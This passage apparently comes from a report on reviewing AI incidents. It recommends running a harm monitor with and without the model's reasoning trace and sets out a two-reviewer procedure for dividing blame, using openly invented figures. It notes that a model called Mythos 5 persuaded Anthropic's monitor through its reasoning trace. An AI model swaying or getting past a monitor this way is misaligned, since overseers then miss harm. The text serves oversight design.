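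A trace can persuade a judge even when the judge starts with a fresh context, as Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded Anthropic's monitor. But hiding the trace can also make a monitor miss harm. A team that uses a monitor to select cases for human review could run it with and without the trace, and review any case that either run flags. This doubles the number of runs and will produce more false alarms.

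**Incident review.** A serious incident justifies two reviewers. One starts with the reasoning trace and the other with the user's account, and each writes down every party's share of the fault. They then exchange records, and each writes a second set of shares before they discuss the case. Averaging the first shares wouldn't be enough, because someone who has read both records may reach a different figure. In the invented figures for the five-view test, the model's average share across the two single-record views is 51 per cent, but readers who saw both records gave it 46 per cent.

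Each reviewer should also name the fact that changed their mind. If they can point to something in the second record, such as the student switching off the prompts, the team can check whether it justifies the change. If the two reviewers still disagree after reading everything, the team should report how each divided the blame or ask a third person.

For a minor incident, one reviewer is probably enough. The reviewer can record a first verdict based on the instruction, the commands, the settings and the harm, then read the trace and the user's circumstances together and revise the verdict.
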